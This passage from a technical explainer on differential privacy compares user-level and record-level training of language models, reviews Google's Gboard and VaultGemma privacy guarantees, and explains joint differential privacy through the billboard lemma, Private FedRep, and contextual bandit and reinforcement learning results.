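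They then fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on two datasets, using the same number of gradient computations for both methods. The Stack Overflow dataset had about 136 million examples from 342,477 users of the programming forum. The CC-News dataset had about 708,000 news articles, with each of 8,759 web domains counted as a "user". They had first removed near-copies of both datasets from the pre-training data, so that the model could not have learned the text already.

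On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as record sampling in every setting, with the largest advantage at small ε and large compute budgets. Both methods always beat the pre-trained model without fine-tuning. User sampling benefits from variety in each person's records because the user's gradients then partly cancel. Their average is shorter, which allows a smaller clipping norm C and therefore less noise. Averaging doesn't provide this benefit if all of a user's gradients point the same way.

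The results for CC-News are less clear. In the 2024 paper, user sampling did better in many settings, especially at small ε or with more computation. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), which describes a later version of the work, reports that record sampling did better when more privacy was wanted or little computation was used. The two accounts agree about computation but not about strict privacy, so a developer with a similar dataset should try both methods. The ε values for CC-News are also partly hypothetical, because the 2024 paper's main experiments calculated them as if there were ten times as many domains.

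The practical advice from these experiments is more settled. For record sampling, capping each user's records at the median number per user worked well. A higher cap adds noise because of the few users with the most records, and a lower one discards too much data. For user sampling on Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was best to increase the number of users per step to 512, with one record each, before taking a second record from any user.

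Chua and colleagues independently compared the same two methods on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails, with each sender as a user. The table gives the perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 28 means the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) is as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens.

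| User-level ε | Record sampling | User sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| No privacy, ten records per sender | 19.53 | 18.64 |

User sampling is better in every row, but by less than 1 per cent in the rows with privacy. Adding privacy makes a far larger difference. Even at ε = 8, perplexity is about 50 per cent higher than without privacy. On a second dataset of book summaries, with each book as the unit, user sampling reached a perplexity of 27.43 at ε = 0.5 and 27.02 at ε = 8, compared with about 24.1 without privacy. A developer who already has record-level software may reasonably decide that the small gain from user sampling isn't worth building a new data pipeline.

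Chua and colleagues assigned each email to its sender, but an email also reveals things about its recipients. If an email belongs to two people, it enters both of their averaged gradients. Removing one person then also changes the other's gradient, so clipping each gradient to C no longer limits one person's influence to C. *It's My Data Too* (2025) addresses this by choosing a subset of the data in which no user has more than k examples and running DP-SGD on that subset. Choosing the subset is a hard optimisation problem when examples have several owners, though trivial when each has only one, and the proposed algorithm favours examples with few owners. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) gives a version that many machines can run in parallel.

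User sampling also has uses besides training a whole model. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies it to the Enron emails to learn only how much weight to give each of several public datasets. These weights are far fewer than a language model's parameters, so the noise vector is much shorter.

### More users or more records per user

In the earlier averaging example, 10,000 people each held 200 numbers between −1 and 1, and the curator needed noise of about 0.001, the same as if each person had held one number. The mechanism has to allow for all of one person's numbers changing from −1 to 1, but real data rarely look like that. If everyone's numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, each person's average of 200 numbers will be close to the overall mean.

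*Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun et al., 2021) turned this observation into an algorithm. The curator first privately finds a narrow range that contains nearly all the users' averages. It then moves any average outside the range to the nearest edge and adds noise in proportion to the range's width. If the assumption about the data is false, the result is less accurate, but the privacy guarantee still holds. In the example, a user's average typically lies within 0.07 of the mean. The range has to hold 10,000 of these averages, so it extends about 0.3 on either side, and the noise falls by a factor of three or four.

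For n users with m records each, the extra error due to privacy falls in proportion to 1/(n√m), both for averages and for a broad class of convex learning problems. Levy and colleagues also proved lower bounds that fall at the same rate. To halve this error, a company therefore needs either twice as many users or four times as many records from each. If users' distributions differ arbitrarily, additional records don't help. With a fixed number of users, some error remains even if each has infinitely many records, but the lower bound on that error is of order e^{−εn}, which is tiny unless εn is small.

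Ghazi and colleagues extended the √m saving from particular problems to almost any learning task. They start from a record-level algorithm and show that, on independent data, replacing all m records of one user usually raises the privacy loss by a factor of only about √m, because the effects of the records partly cancel. DP must hold for every dataset, so their method first privately tests whether the dataset is close to one where this bound fails, and returns nothing if it is. The number of users needed for privacy then shrinks by a factor of about √m, and the number needed to control ordinary sampling error shrinks by a factor of m.

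The saving from extra records per user is different under pure DP. Learning a classification rule to within an error α provably requires a number of users of order d/ε + d/(εαm), where d measures the complexity of the class of rules and m is the number of records per user. Extra records help until each user has about 1/α of them, so at a target error of 1 per cent, going beyond roughly a hundred records per user achieves little.

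These theorems have influenced practice less than one might expect. The general transformation of Ghazi and colleagues involves a search whose running time can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the data. Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, criticize earlier algorithms for convex problems because they require restrictive smoothness assumptions and a number of users that grows with the size of the model. Chua and colleagues tested a theoretically optimal method by Asi and Liu, which adds less noise when users' gradients are close together. The method would have beaten plain user sampling only if the gradients lay within about a tenth of the clip norm of each other, but in their data the distance was about the whole clip norm.

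It is unrealistic to assume that a person's records are independent, since each word someone types depends on the words before it. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (Gupta, Guzmán and Ullah, 2026) drops this assumption for Markov chains, a simple kind of sequence that moves among S states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each user supplies a sequence of T steps, and the curator wants to estimate all the transition probabilities to within α. Let π be the share of time the chain spends in its rarest state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, sampling error alone requires S/(πTα²) users. Record-level privacy adds S/(επTα), and user-level privacy adds S^{3/2}/(αε√(πT)) plus log(1/δ)/ε, which does not depend on T.

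With 10 states, π = 0.05, sequences of length T = 2,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, controlling sampling error requires about 10 users. Excluding the term in δ, record-level privacy adds about 1 user and user-level privacy adds about 32. If the sequences are four times as long, the figures become 2.5, 0.25 and 16. Protecting single steps therefore requires few extra users in this example, while protecting whole people accounts for most of the users needed, and its share grows with sequence length. The user-level bounds are nearly tight when sequences are long enough to visit every state often, but they assume that all users follow the same chain, which is not true of real phone users.

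### Keyboards and other deployments

The largest deployments are the language models in Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones. Google trains them by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a server. The phone usually takes several training steps and then clips the total change to the model instead of a single gradient. *A Generative Framework for Personalized Learning and Estimation* (Ozkara, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) extends user-level guarantees to personalised training.

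Google could not use the accounting described above because it cannot pick phones at random. McMahan, Xu and Zhang explain in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) that a phone can take part only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Their solution is DP-FTRL, a family of algorithms that replaces random sampling with noise correlated from round to round. The current model depends on the running total of all updates, and independent noise would build up in that total with every round. DP-FTRL subtracts part of the earlier noise in later rounds, so the total is more accurate for the same privacy. The privacy calculation depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds separate its contributions, so a timer on each phone keeps it out for some days after each contribution.

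A Spanish model became the first Gboard language model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report an ε of 8.9 for that model and between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than 30 others. Better practices later reduced the Spanish model's ε to 5.37, and a better way of correlating the noise reduced it to 3.42 without increasing the number of phones per round. The Portuguese model for Brazil reached 0.994 because it had a large population of phones available for training. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, compared with the usual 6,500 or so, and none could contribute more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

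At ε = 13.69, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of about 880,000, so the guarantee by itself rules out very little. Xu and Zhang nevertheless regard values around 10 as reasonable for machine learning, and point to evidence that real attacks are much less successful than the bound allows. Each reported ε covers only one model, so a phone that contributes to several models has a larger total ε.

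*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that Google had trained on user data had a DP guarantee. Pre-training on artificial conversations written by a larger model improved next-word prediction accuracy by a relative 22.8 per cent over pre-training on web text. After private training on real users' data, the models pre-trained on artificial conversations were only slightly more accurate than those pre-trained on web text. Private training still improved the models significantly, so they learned from users' data despite the noise.

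*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data that only specific, published programs can decrypt, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Outsiders can read the programs and check that they add the required noise. Since all the data arrive before training starts, the system can also space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. Google has used it to train Gboard models faster than before, with higher accuracy and smaller ε. The design weakens the assumption of an honest curator but doesn't remove it, because current protected hardware has known security weaknesses.

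Published values of ε are comparable only if the units are the same, and they often aren't:

| Release | Unit of protection | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Spanish (Spain), 2022 | All data on one device | 8.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gboard, Spanish (Spain), by 2024 | All data on one device | 3.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gboard, Portuguese (Brazil), 2024 | All data on one device | 0.994 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Environmental Insights Explorer (travel statistics) | One user's data for one week | 2 | 0 |
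| VaultGemma, 2025 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | up to 2.0 | up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In Gboard, the "user" is strictly a device, so someone who types on two phones has twice the stated ε. According to a list of deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy unit for Environmental Insights Explorer, a Google service, is one week of a traveller's data, so the ε for one traveller can add up to 104 over a year.

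VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is the easiest to misread because, as *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains, it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than users. The developers split and merged documents to make sequences of that length. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, present the model as the most capable language model trained from scratch with DP. Çelebi (2025), in *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy*, gives its ε as at most 2.0, lower than for most of the keyboard models. But for a person whose writing fills ten sequences, group privacy gives an ε of 20 and a δ of about 0.008.

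## How is joint differential privacy achieved?

A model trained with user-level DP can also be a starting point for personalisation. For example, every phone might download the same DP-trained keyboard model, adapt it to its owner's messages and never send the result anywhere. Each adapted model may fit its owner closely, but other phones receive nothing that depends on user i's messages except the common model, and DP limits what that model reveals. The system therefore satisfies joint DP with the same ε and δ as the common model.

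### The billboard lemma

*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) stated this principle as the billboard lemma. The curator runs an algorithm B on everyone's data D and publishes the output B(D), as if on a billboard. Each user j then computes fⱼ(Sⱼ, B(D)) from the published output and their own data Sⱼ. If B satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, the list of all users' results satisfies (ε, δ)-joint DP for any functions fⱼ.

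To prove it, take any user i and two datasets D and D′ that differ only in Sᵢ. Let E be any set of possible lists of the other users' results, and let E* be the set of billboard messages that would lead to a list in E. Whether a message b belongs to E* depends only on the values fⱼ(Sⱼ, b) for users j other than i. Their data are the same in D and D′, so E* is also the same. Therefore

Pr[others' results under D ∈ E] = Pr[B(D) ∈ E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B(D′) ∈ E*] + δ = e^ε · Pr[others' results under D′ ∈ E] + δ,

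which is the joint DP inequality. User i's own function fᵢ never appears in the proof, so it can use Sᵢ without any restriction. The other users also see the billboard itself, but this changes nothing. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) states the lemma with the published message as one of the outputs, and the same proof works.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) gives a simple example, in which an agency wants to give aid to the people with the lowest welfare scores. The curator adds noise to counts of how many people fall below each possible cutoff, and uses the noisy counts to choose one cutoff for everybody. Each person gets aid if their own score is below it. The noise could lead the agency to promise more aid than it can afford, so the algorithm sets the cutoff low enough to make this unlikely, which may leave some of the budget unspent.

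Hsu and colleagues designed a more elaborate billboard for assigning people goods that each come in several identical copies. Their algorithm simulates an auction. Prices start at zero, and people take turns to bid for the good whose value to them most exceeds its price. A good's price rises after it receives a fixed number of bids. The billboard shows noisy running counts of the bids. Each person can use these counts to work out the prices, replay their own bids and see which good they won. Nobody pays these prices, which only coordinate people's choices.

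Each extra bid lets one person change the counts further, so the counts need more noise. The simulated auction therefore stops while a small share of the bidders are still unsatisfied, which caps the number of bids per person at a level that doesn't depend on the number of people or goods. The algorithm also reserves some copies of each good, because people who act separately on noisy counts may claim too many.

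Hsu and colleagues note that earlier work, including McSherry and Mironov's private recommender from 2009, had used billboards without calling them that. They prefer billboards to other jointly private algorithms because the curator can broadcast one message instead of sending every user a secret output over a secure channel, although users still need a secure way to submit their data. Most private personalisation methods use a billboard, but joint DP is possible without one, and Aliakbarpour and colleagues compare the two approaches.

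### Private FedRep, step by step

In the keyboard example, the phones personalise the model only after the common training has finished. Learning the shared and personal parts together is often better, but then the personal parts influence what goes on the billboard. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) presents Private FedRep, an algorithm that does this safely by adding user-level privacy to an existing method called FedRep.

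Each of n users has m records, and each record consists of a vector x of d features and a number y to predict. Suppose a service wants to predict how each person will rate a film from 50 facts about it, and each person has rated only ten films. Ten ratings are not enough to fit 50 coefficients. But people's tastes may depend on only two combinations of these facts, such as how funny and how violent a film is. A matrix U with d rows and k columns, here 50 and 2, can then describe the combinations for everyone. Each user i needs only a vector vᵢ of k numbers, measuring how much that person likes each combination. The predicted rating is the inner product of x with Uvᵢ.

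The algorithm starts from a rough guess at U and repeats the following steps for T rounds:

1. The server sends the current U to all the users.
2. Each user fits vᵢ to one batch of their own records, treating U as fixed.
3. On a second batch, the user computes the gradient of the prediction error with respect to U, treating vᵢ as fixed, and sends it to the server.
4. The server clips each gradient to a maximum length ψ, averages the clipped gradients over all n users and adds Gaussian noise to each of the d × k entries.
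5. The server moves U a small step against the noisy average and then re-orthogonalises it, which means replacing its columns with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space.

After the last round, the server publishes U. Each user fits vᵢ once more, on the half of their records they set aside at the beginning, and keeps the result private.

Using two non-overlapping batches in each round makes it possible to prove that the gradients are shorter, so the server can use a smaller ψ and add less noise. Re-orthogonalising U is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It keeps the size of U constant, so the noise from one round cannot inflate the gradients in the next.

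### How much noise it needs

The noise in each entry has standard deviation

σ̂ = C · ψ · √(T · log(1/δ)) / (n · ε),

where C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. We can work out a value from the Gaussian formula in the first section. Replacing one user removes one clipped gradient and adds another, each of length at most ψ, so the average moves by at most 2ψ/n. Over T rounds with independent noise, the privacy loss is the same as for a single release with sensitivity 2ψ√T/n. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the required noise is 5.35 times the sensitivity, so σ̂ is about 10.7 · ψ√T/n.

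With 20,000 users and five rounds, this is 0.0012ψ per entry. The noise matrix has 100 entries in the film example, so its length is about 0.012ψ, or roughly 1 per cent of the longest gradient the server accepts. With only 200 users, its length would be about 1.2ψ, which is longer than any gradient the server accepts.

Snedeker and colleagues set ψ proportional to (R + Γ)Γ√(dk), up to logarithmic factors. R is the scale of the random error in the ratings, and Γ is the length of the longest true personal vector. If their assumptions about the data are right, clipping at this level almost never changes a gradient. If they are wrong, only the accuracy is at risk, because the server clips every gradient anyway. (The clipping formula printed in the paper divides by the gradient's length once too often. The usual clipping rule is the correct one.)

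The noise formula does not cover the initial guess at U. This guess must be at least partly right to be useful, so a separate algorithm calculates it from the users' data. Each user multiplies pairs of their records together to form a d × d matrix. The server clips and averages these matrices, adds noise and keeps the k strongest directions. This computation has its own ε and δ, which add to those of the main rounds, so running both parts at ε = 1 gives a total ε of 2.

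### How accurate the result is

The accuracy guarantee concerns the excess risk: how much larger the average squared prediction error on new records is than it would be with the true U and the true personal vectors. If R, Γ and the ratio Λ/λ explained below are treated as constants, then with high probability

excess risk ≤ Õ( d²k/(n²ε²s⁴) + d/(nms⁴) ) + k/m.

The notation Õ hides constants and logarithms. s² is the average squared size of the users' true personal vectors along the direction in which that average is smallest. For example, if hardly anyone cares how violent a film is, s is small, and the ratings contain little information about the column of U for violence. The algorithm must be given a lower bound λ on s and an upper bound Λ on the corresponding value for the direction in which the average is largest. When Λ/λ is not close to constant, the first two terms grow by a factor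 of (Λ/λ)².

The first term is the error added by privacy. The second is the ordinary error from learning U from nm records, and the third is the error from fitting k personal numbers to one person's m records. If the personal vectors in the film example have length 1 and are spread evenly over the two directions, then s² = 1/2. For 20,000 users and ε = 1, the three terms are then 0.00005, 0.001 and 0.2, ignoring the hidden factors. Those factors could be large, but judging by the terms' relative sizes, privacy seems to add little error here, and most of the error seems to come from having only ten ratings per person. With 200 users, the privacy term rises to 0.5 and becomes the largest.

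The third term contains no ε because the final fit stays private and needs no noise. Under full DP, the curator would also have to limit how much each vᵢ reveals about its owner's ratings.

The initial guess requires at least on the order of d^{3/2}/(εs²) users, or about 700 in this example before hidden factors are included. When only a rough model is needed, this requirement can be stricter than that of the main rounds, so using the main bound alone can make a small system look more feasible than it is.

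*Differentially Private Model Personalization* (Jain, Rush and colleagues, 2021) gave an earlier billboard algorithm for the same problem. In the same notation, its privacy term is d³k²/(n²ε²s⁴), which is dk times as large as Private FedRep's. (The original paper has k⁵ instead of k² because its personal vectors have length about √k instead of 1.) In the film example dk is 100, and the privacy term falls with the square of n, so Private FedRep needs about a tenth as many users for the same privacy error, again ignoring hidden factors. The advantage is smaller if Λ/λ is large.

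The earlier algorithm also alternates between the personal vectors and U, but it uses a different group of users in each round, so a user's privacy loss does not build up over the rounds. But the server solves for the best U outright in every round, using a table of statistics with dk rows and dk columns. In the film example, it adds noise to a 100 × 100 table, while Private FedRep adds noise to 100 numbers. This probably explains much of the difference. Gradients are also easier to compute on users' own devices, and Snedeker and colleagues say that the older method cannot be directly converted to work that way.

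Both results apply to linear models with squared error. Jain and colleagues assume normally distributed features. Snedeker and colleagues allow each user's features to have a different distribution, as long as its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. They still require the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which they acknowledge is untrue of many real applications. The bound is also on the average error across users, so the error for someone with unusual tastes may be much higher.

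Both papers also analyse another way to fill a billboard besides noisy gradients. The exponential mechanism picks one candidate U at random from a long list, favouring those that work well. Snedeker and colleagues use it for yes-or-no predictions. A candidate's score is the average error rate users could achieve with it if each chose their best personal vector. Each user's error rate lies between 0 and 1, so one person can change the average by at most 1/n. This method gives pure DP, and its error bound does not depend on d, because a random projection first reduces the number of features. The method shows what is possible in principle, but it is impractical because the list of candidates is far too long to search. With 100 projected features, k = 2 and a spacing of 0.1 between candidates, the list could contain about 10²³⁰ of them.

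### What can be published

The company may publish the final U, every intermediate version and every noisy average, because the noise formula covers all T rounds. Someone who joins later can download U and fit a personal vector to their own records. Snedeker and colleagues prove that the newcomer gets nearly the same accuracy guarantee, with their number of records in the last term. The newcomer's data had no effect on U, so U reveals nothing about them beyond general facts.

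The personal vector vᵢ must stay with user i, and so must the finished model Uvᵢ, because anyone who has Uvᵢ and the published U can recover vᵢ. The final fit adds no noise, so vᵢ exactly solves a set of equations in the user's ratings. Someone who has vᵢ and knows which films the user rated, and all but one of the ratings used in the fit, can normally solve these equations for the missing rating. The paper's pseudocode could mislead a programmer because it returns U and all the personal vectors together. In the billboard model, each personal vector is output only to its owner.

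The less obvious risk is that gradients can reveal the personal vector vᵢ, even though vᵢ never leaves the user's device during training. For squared error, user i's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, g and vᵢ, where g is the sum of the user's feature vectors, each weighted by the current prediction error on that record. Every row of the gradient is therefore a multiple of vᵢ, so anyone who sees one raw gradient can usually recover vᵢ up to a scale factor.

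Clipping does not prevent this because it only shrinks the gradient. Averaging is not enough either, because the other n − 1 users could pool their gradients and subtract them from an exact average to recover user i's gradient. The noise protects user i from the other users, but not from the server, which is the trusted curator here and receives the individual gradients.

The billboard lemma still applies even though the personal vectors influence U. In each round, vᵢ and user i's gradient depend only on the published U and user i's records. The DP guarantee for the noisy average holds however the gradient changes within the clipping limit, so it also covers changes that come through vᵢ. For the same reason, the personal part of a model can be more complex than a short vector. In *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney and colleagues, 2022), each user also corrects a few individual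 coefficients and keeps these corrections private along with their vector.

A real system also has to control less direct leaks. Google's *Differential privacy semantics for ODP*, a design document for personalisation on phones, draws a trust boundary around the user's device and protected server hardware. Local parameters stay inside the boundary, and anything that leaves must satisfy DP. The protected hardware, instead of the developer's server, averages the gradients and adds the noise. If a phone downloads only the parameters it needs, its choice could reveal the user's interests, so the design assumes a distributor that hides which phone downloaded what. Predictions based on private features can also reveal those features, so the document suggests making such predictions on the device and restricting what the process that displays them can send out.

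### Repeated runs

Most services retrain their models, so the same person's data enters many runs. Joint DP composes like full DP as long as no run uses the private outputs of another. In each run, the outputs that all the other users receive together satisfy the (ε, δ)-DP inequality with respect to Sᵢ. The basic composition theorem, which *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states for full DP, therefore gives (rε, rδ)-joint DP for r runs. This guarantee holds even if the other users save everything they receive and pool it at the end.

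The stronger composition theorem also carries over. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which r runs have a total ε if each has ε/√(8r · log(1/δ)), with an extra δ added to the total δ. For daily retraining over a year and an extra δ of 10⁻⁶, each run can have about 1/201 of the total ε, compared with 1/365 under basic composition. For weekly retraining, basic composition is better because it allows each run 1/52 of the total, compared with about 1/76. For this δ, the stronger theorem only helps after about 110 runs.

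These rules fail if a later run treats earlier private outputs as public. For example, an algorithm that returns each user's own data to that user satisfies joint DP with ε = 0, but a second run that published those outputs would reveal everyone's data.

Rogers and colleagues prove a lemma for systems that need to reuse private outputs. Suppose the first step satisfies (ε₁, δ)-joint DP, and the second satisfies pure ε₂-DP with respect to changes in one user's output from the first step. The final result then satisfies full DP with parameters ε₁ + 2ε₂ and δ. To compare the results under D and D′, the proof first replaces user i's output from the first step with an arbitrary fixed one, which adds ε₂. It then changes Sᵢ, which affects the other users' outputs and adds ε₁ and δ. Finally, it replaces the fixed output with the one user i would receive under D′, which adds another ε₂.

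They use this lemma to set road tolls. Their algorithm first calculates a route for each driver under joint DP with parameter ε/4. It then counts the cars on each road, adds noise with parameter ε/4, and calculates the tolls from the noisy counts. All drivers see the same tolls, so the tolls must satisfy full DP. The lemma shows that they do, with parameter 3ε/4. A company could publish the average of its users' personal vectors in a similar way. If training has ε = 1 and the company clips the vectors and adds enough noise to the average for pure DP with ε = 0.1, the average satisfies full DP with ε = 1.2.

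With a billboard, later runs can use everything that earlier runs published, because the composition theorems hold even when each computation depends on previous DP outputs. Only updates to the shared part use up the privacy budget (ε), so users can refit their personal parts as often as they like, provided that they keep the results private. A keyboard can therefore adapt to its owner every day even if the company updates the shared model only a few times a year.

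## Which learning tasks are possible under joint privacy but not under full differential privacy?

In a billboard algorithm, the privacy guarantee for each user's data does not cover that user's own result. In some tasks this exclusion only improves accuracy, but in others no useful algorithm can exist without it, because a good result for a user has to depend heavily on that user's data.

### Allocating goods

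Suppose each person wants exactly one of k goods, and there are enough copies of each for everyone. Without privacy, everyone can get the good they want, but under full DP with δ = 0, most people may have to go without it.

To see why, take one person and keep everyone else's data fixed. Let pⱼ be the probability that she gets good j if she wants good j. If she wants another good l instead, full DP requires her probability of getting j to be at least e^(−ε) · pⱼ. Her probabilities over all the goods add up to at most 1, so

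p_l + e^(−ε) · (the sum of pⱼ over all j other than l) ≤ 1.

Averaged over the k goods she might want, her chance of getting the right one is therefore at most e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε). Randomised response achieves this chance, as in the ad example (23 per cent with ten options at ε = 1), so no algorithm can do better. Under joint DP, the algorithm can give everyone what they want with ε = 0, because the good each person receives doesn't depend on anyone else's wishes.

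An aid programme like the one Jacobsen and Kohli study has the same difficulty if it publishes the list of recipients. Suppose a tenth of the applicants are poor, the budget covers exactly that many people, and the algorithm treats applicants with the same status alike. An applicant who is not poor then has at most a one-in-nine chance of aid, even if the whole budget goes to people who are not poor. At ε = 1, being recorded as poor can multiply an applicant's chance by at most 2.7, so the programme can reach at most about 30 per cent of the poor. If each applicant learns only their own result, the noisy cutoff described earlier can reach nearly all of the poor.

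Some allocation problems remain unsolvable under joint DP. For example, suppose two flatmates are dividing two rooms. The first wants one particular room, and the second is happy with either. In the best allocation, the second flatmate gets the room the first doesn't want, and so learns the first one's preference. Joint DP forbids this. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the second flatmate can get the right room at most 73 per cent of the time, averaged over the first one's two possible preferences. Otherwise, at least one of them goes without a room they want. Hsu and colleagues prove that, in general, accurate allocation under joint DP requires several copies of each good. With many copies, one person's choice hardly affects what is left for the others.

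### Why full DP fails for contextual bandits

An online shop that suggests products has to learn which suggestions work while it is making them. Researchers model this as a contextual bandit. In each round, a customer arrives with a context, such as a search query and past purchases. The algorithm picks an action (often called an arm) and sees the reward for that action only. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. The algorithm is learning if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds n, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to n, the average loss stays about the same and the algorithm never gets close to the best choices.

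Shariff and Sheffet (2018) proved in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* that full DP makes regret grow in proportion to n. Their example has two arms and two contexts, and a fair coin decides the context in each round. In context 1, arm 1 has an expected reward of 1 and arm 2 has −1. In context 2, these are swapped. Choosing the wrong arm therefore adds 2 to the regret.

Take any round t, and let p₁ be the probability that the algorithm chooses arm 1 if the context is 1. Let p₂ be the probability that it chooses arm 1 if the context is 2. The two situations differ only in one customer's data, and full DP covers the action that this customer receives, so

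p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ, and therefore p₂ ≥ e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ).

The algorithm makes a mistake if it chooses arm 2 in context 1 or arm 1 in context 2. Each context has probability ½, and each mistake costs 2, so the expected regret in round t is

½ · 2 · (1 − p₁) + ½ · 2 · p₂ = 1 − p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 − (1 − e^(−ε)) · p₁ − e^(−ε) · δ.

If ε is below ln 2, then 1 − e^(−ε) is below ½. Since p₁ is at most 1 and δ is below 0.25, the right-hand side is greater than 1 − ½ − ¼ = ¼. This holds in every round, so the total expected regret is at least n/4. (The last line of the printed proof has arm 2 in one place where it should have arm 1.)

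The limits on ε and δ are only there to give a round number. Applying the DP inequality in both directions shows that the regret is at least 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) per round, for any ε. With negligible δ, this bound is 0.54 at ε = 1, compared with 1 for random guessing. At ε = 5 it is only 0.013, which still adds up to more than 13,000 over a million rounds.

The proof also applies to an algorithm that knows from the start which arm is better in each context. Such an algorithm would have the same regret, because it could not act on that knowledge without revealing the context. Under joint DP, it would have no regret.

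Full DP does not cause this problem in ordinary bandits, where there are no contexts and the same arm is best for everyone. For k arms, Shariff and Sheffet prove that pure DP adds regret of at least order k · log(n)/ε, which grows far more slowly than n.

### Learning from noisy running sums

For joint DP, Shariff and Sheffet adapted LinUCB, a standard algorithm. LinUCB describes each possible action for the current customer by a vector x of d features, and assumes that the expected reward is the inner product of x with an unknown vector θ shared by all customers. It needs only two summaries of the past: the sum of the matrices xxᵀ for the chosen actions, and the sum of the vectors xy, where y is the observed reward. It estimates θ from these sums by linear regression, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions in directions the algorithm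 has rarely tried. Without it, the algorithm might never learn that a neglected action is good.

The private version adds noise to both sums and leaves the rest of the method almost unchanged. It can use the current customer's context without noise, because joint DP doesn't cover the action this customer receives.

However, the sums change after every round, and the first customer's data affects all n running totals. Adding fresh noise to each total would therefore require very large noise, so Shariff and Sheffet use a binary tree. Each leaf holds one round's data, and each higher node holds the noisy sum of the leaves below it. To get the total for the first seven rounds, the algorithm adds the nodes for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7. With a million rounds, each customer's data enters at most 21 nodes, and each total needs at most 21.

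Noise can also give the sum of the matrices xxᵀ negative eigenvalues, which the exact sum never has, and the formula for the bonus then no longer works. The algorithm prevents this by adding a large enough multiple of the identity matrix.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret is at most about d√n + d^(3/4) · √n/√ε. Privacy adds the second term, which exceeds the first only if ε is below 1/√d, or 0.2 for 25 features. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts. If the best action always beats the others by at least a fixed margin, regret grows only like a power of log n.

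Shariff and Sheffet's definition of joint DP is weaker than the one in the first section, because it covers only the actions that later users receive. Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020) show the difference with a counter in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*. Each user holds a bit, and the algorithm tells each user the total so far plus a random number that it draws once and reuses in every round. Later users can't work out an earlier user's bit, because they don't know the random number. But if the user just before the target saw 412.3, and the user just after saw 414.3 and holds a 1, subtracting the first total from the second removes the random number. This leaves 2, the sum of the target's bit and the next user's, so the target's bit must be 1.

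The counter satisfies the weaker definition but gives no protection against these two users together. The tree algorithm does not have this weakness, because its whole sequence of noisy sums is differentially private. But a designer who checks a new algorithm only against the weaker definition could miss such an attack.

### Interactions with several steps

In reinforcement learning, a user stays for several steps, and each action can affect what happens to that user next. Suppose a clinic sees each patient for H = 5 visits. At each visit, the patient is in one of S = 10 conditions, and the clinic picks one of A = 3 treatments. Each patient's visits form an episode, and there are K episodes. A contextual bandit is the special case with one visit per patient, so in general full DP again forces regret to grow in proportion to K.

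Vietri and colleagues gave the first joint DP algorithm for this problem with a proven regret bound. Their definition covers the outputs of all other users, earlier and later, and the final policy. These papers treat each episode as a separate user. For each visit, the algorithm tallies how often each treatment followed each condition, how much reward it earned, and which condition came next. In the clinic example, this takes 1,800 noisy counters. Each patient adds to at most 15 of them, so each counter can have ε/15 instead of ε/1,800, which would make the counts useless.

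Ignoring logarithms, Vietri and colleagues stated a regret of at most

H² · √(SAK) + S²AH³/ε.

The second term, which is due to privacy, doesn't grow with K except through a logarithm. The noise in a counter stays about the same size while the count grows, so after N visits the relative error is proportional to 1/N. Adding up these errors over all visits gives the logarithm. In the clinic example at ε = 1, the two terms are equal after 75,000 patients, and the learning term is larger from then on. At ε = 0.1, they are equal after 7.5 million patients.

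Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, found a gap in the proof. One lemma uses the noisy estimates of rewards and transitions in place of the true values, which leaves out an error term. The usual method of bounding such a term fails because it requires a value function fixed in advance, and this one depends on the same data as the estimates. They believe the best bound for the original algorithm has an extra factor of √S in the first term, or about 3.2 for the clinic. The gap affects only the regret bound, not the privacy guarantee.

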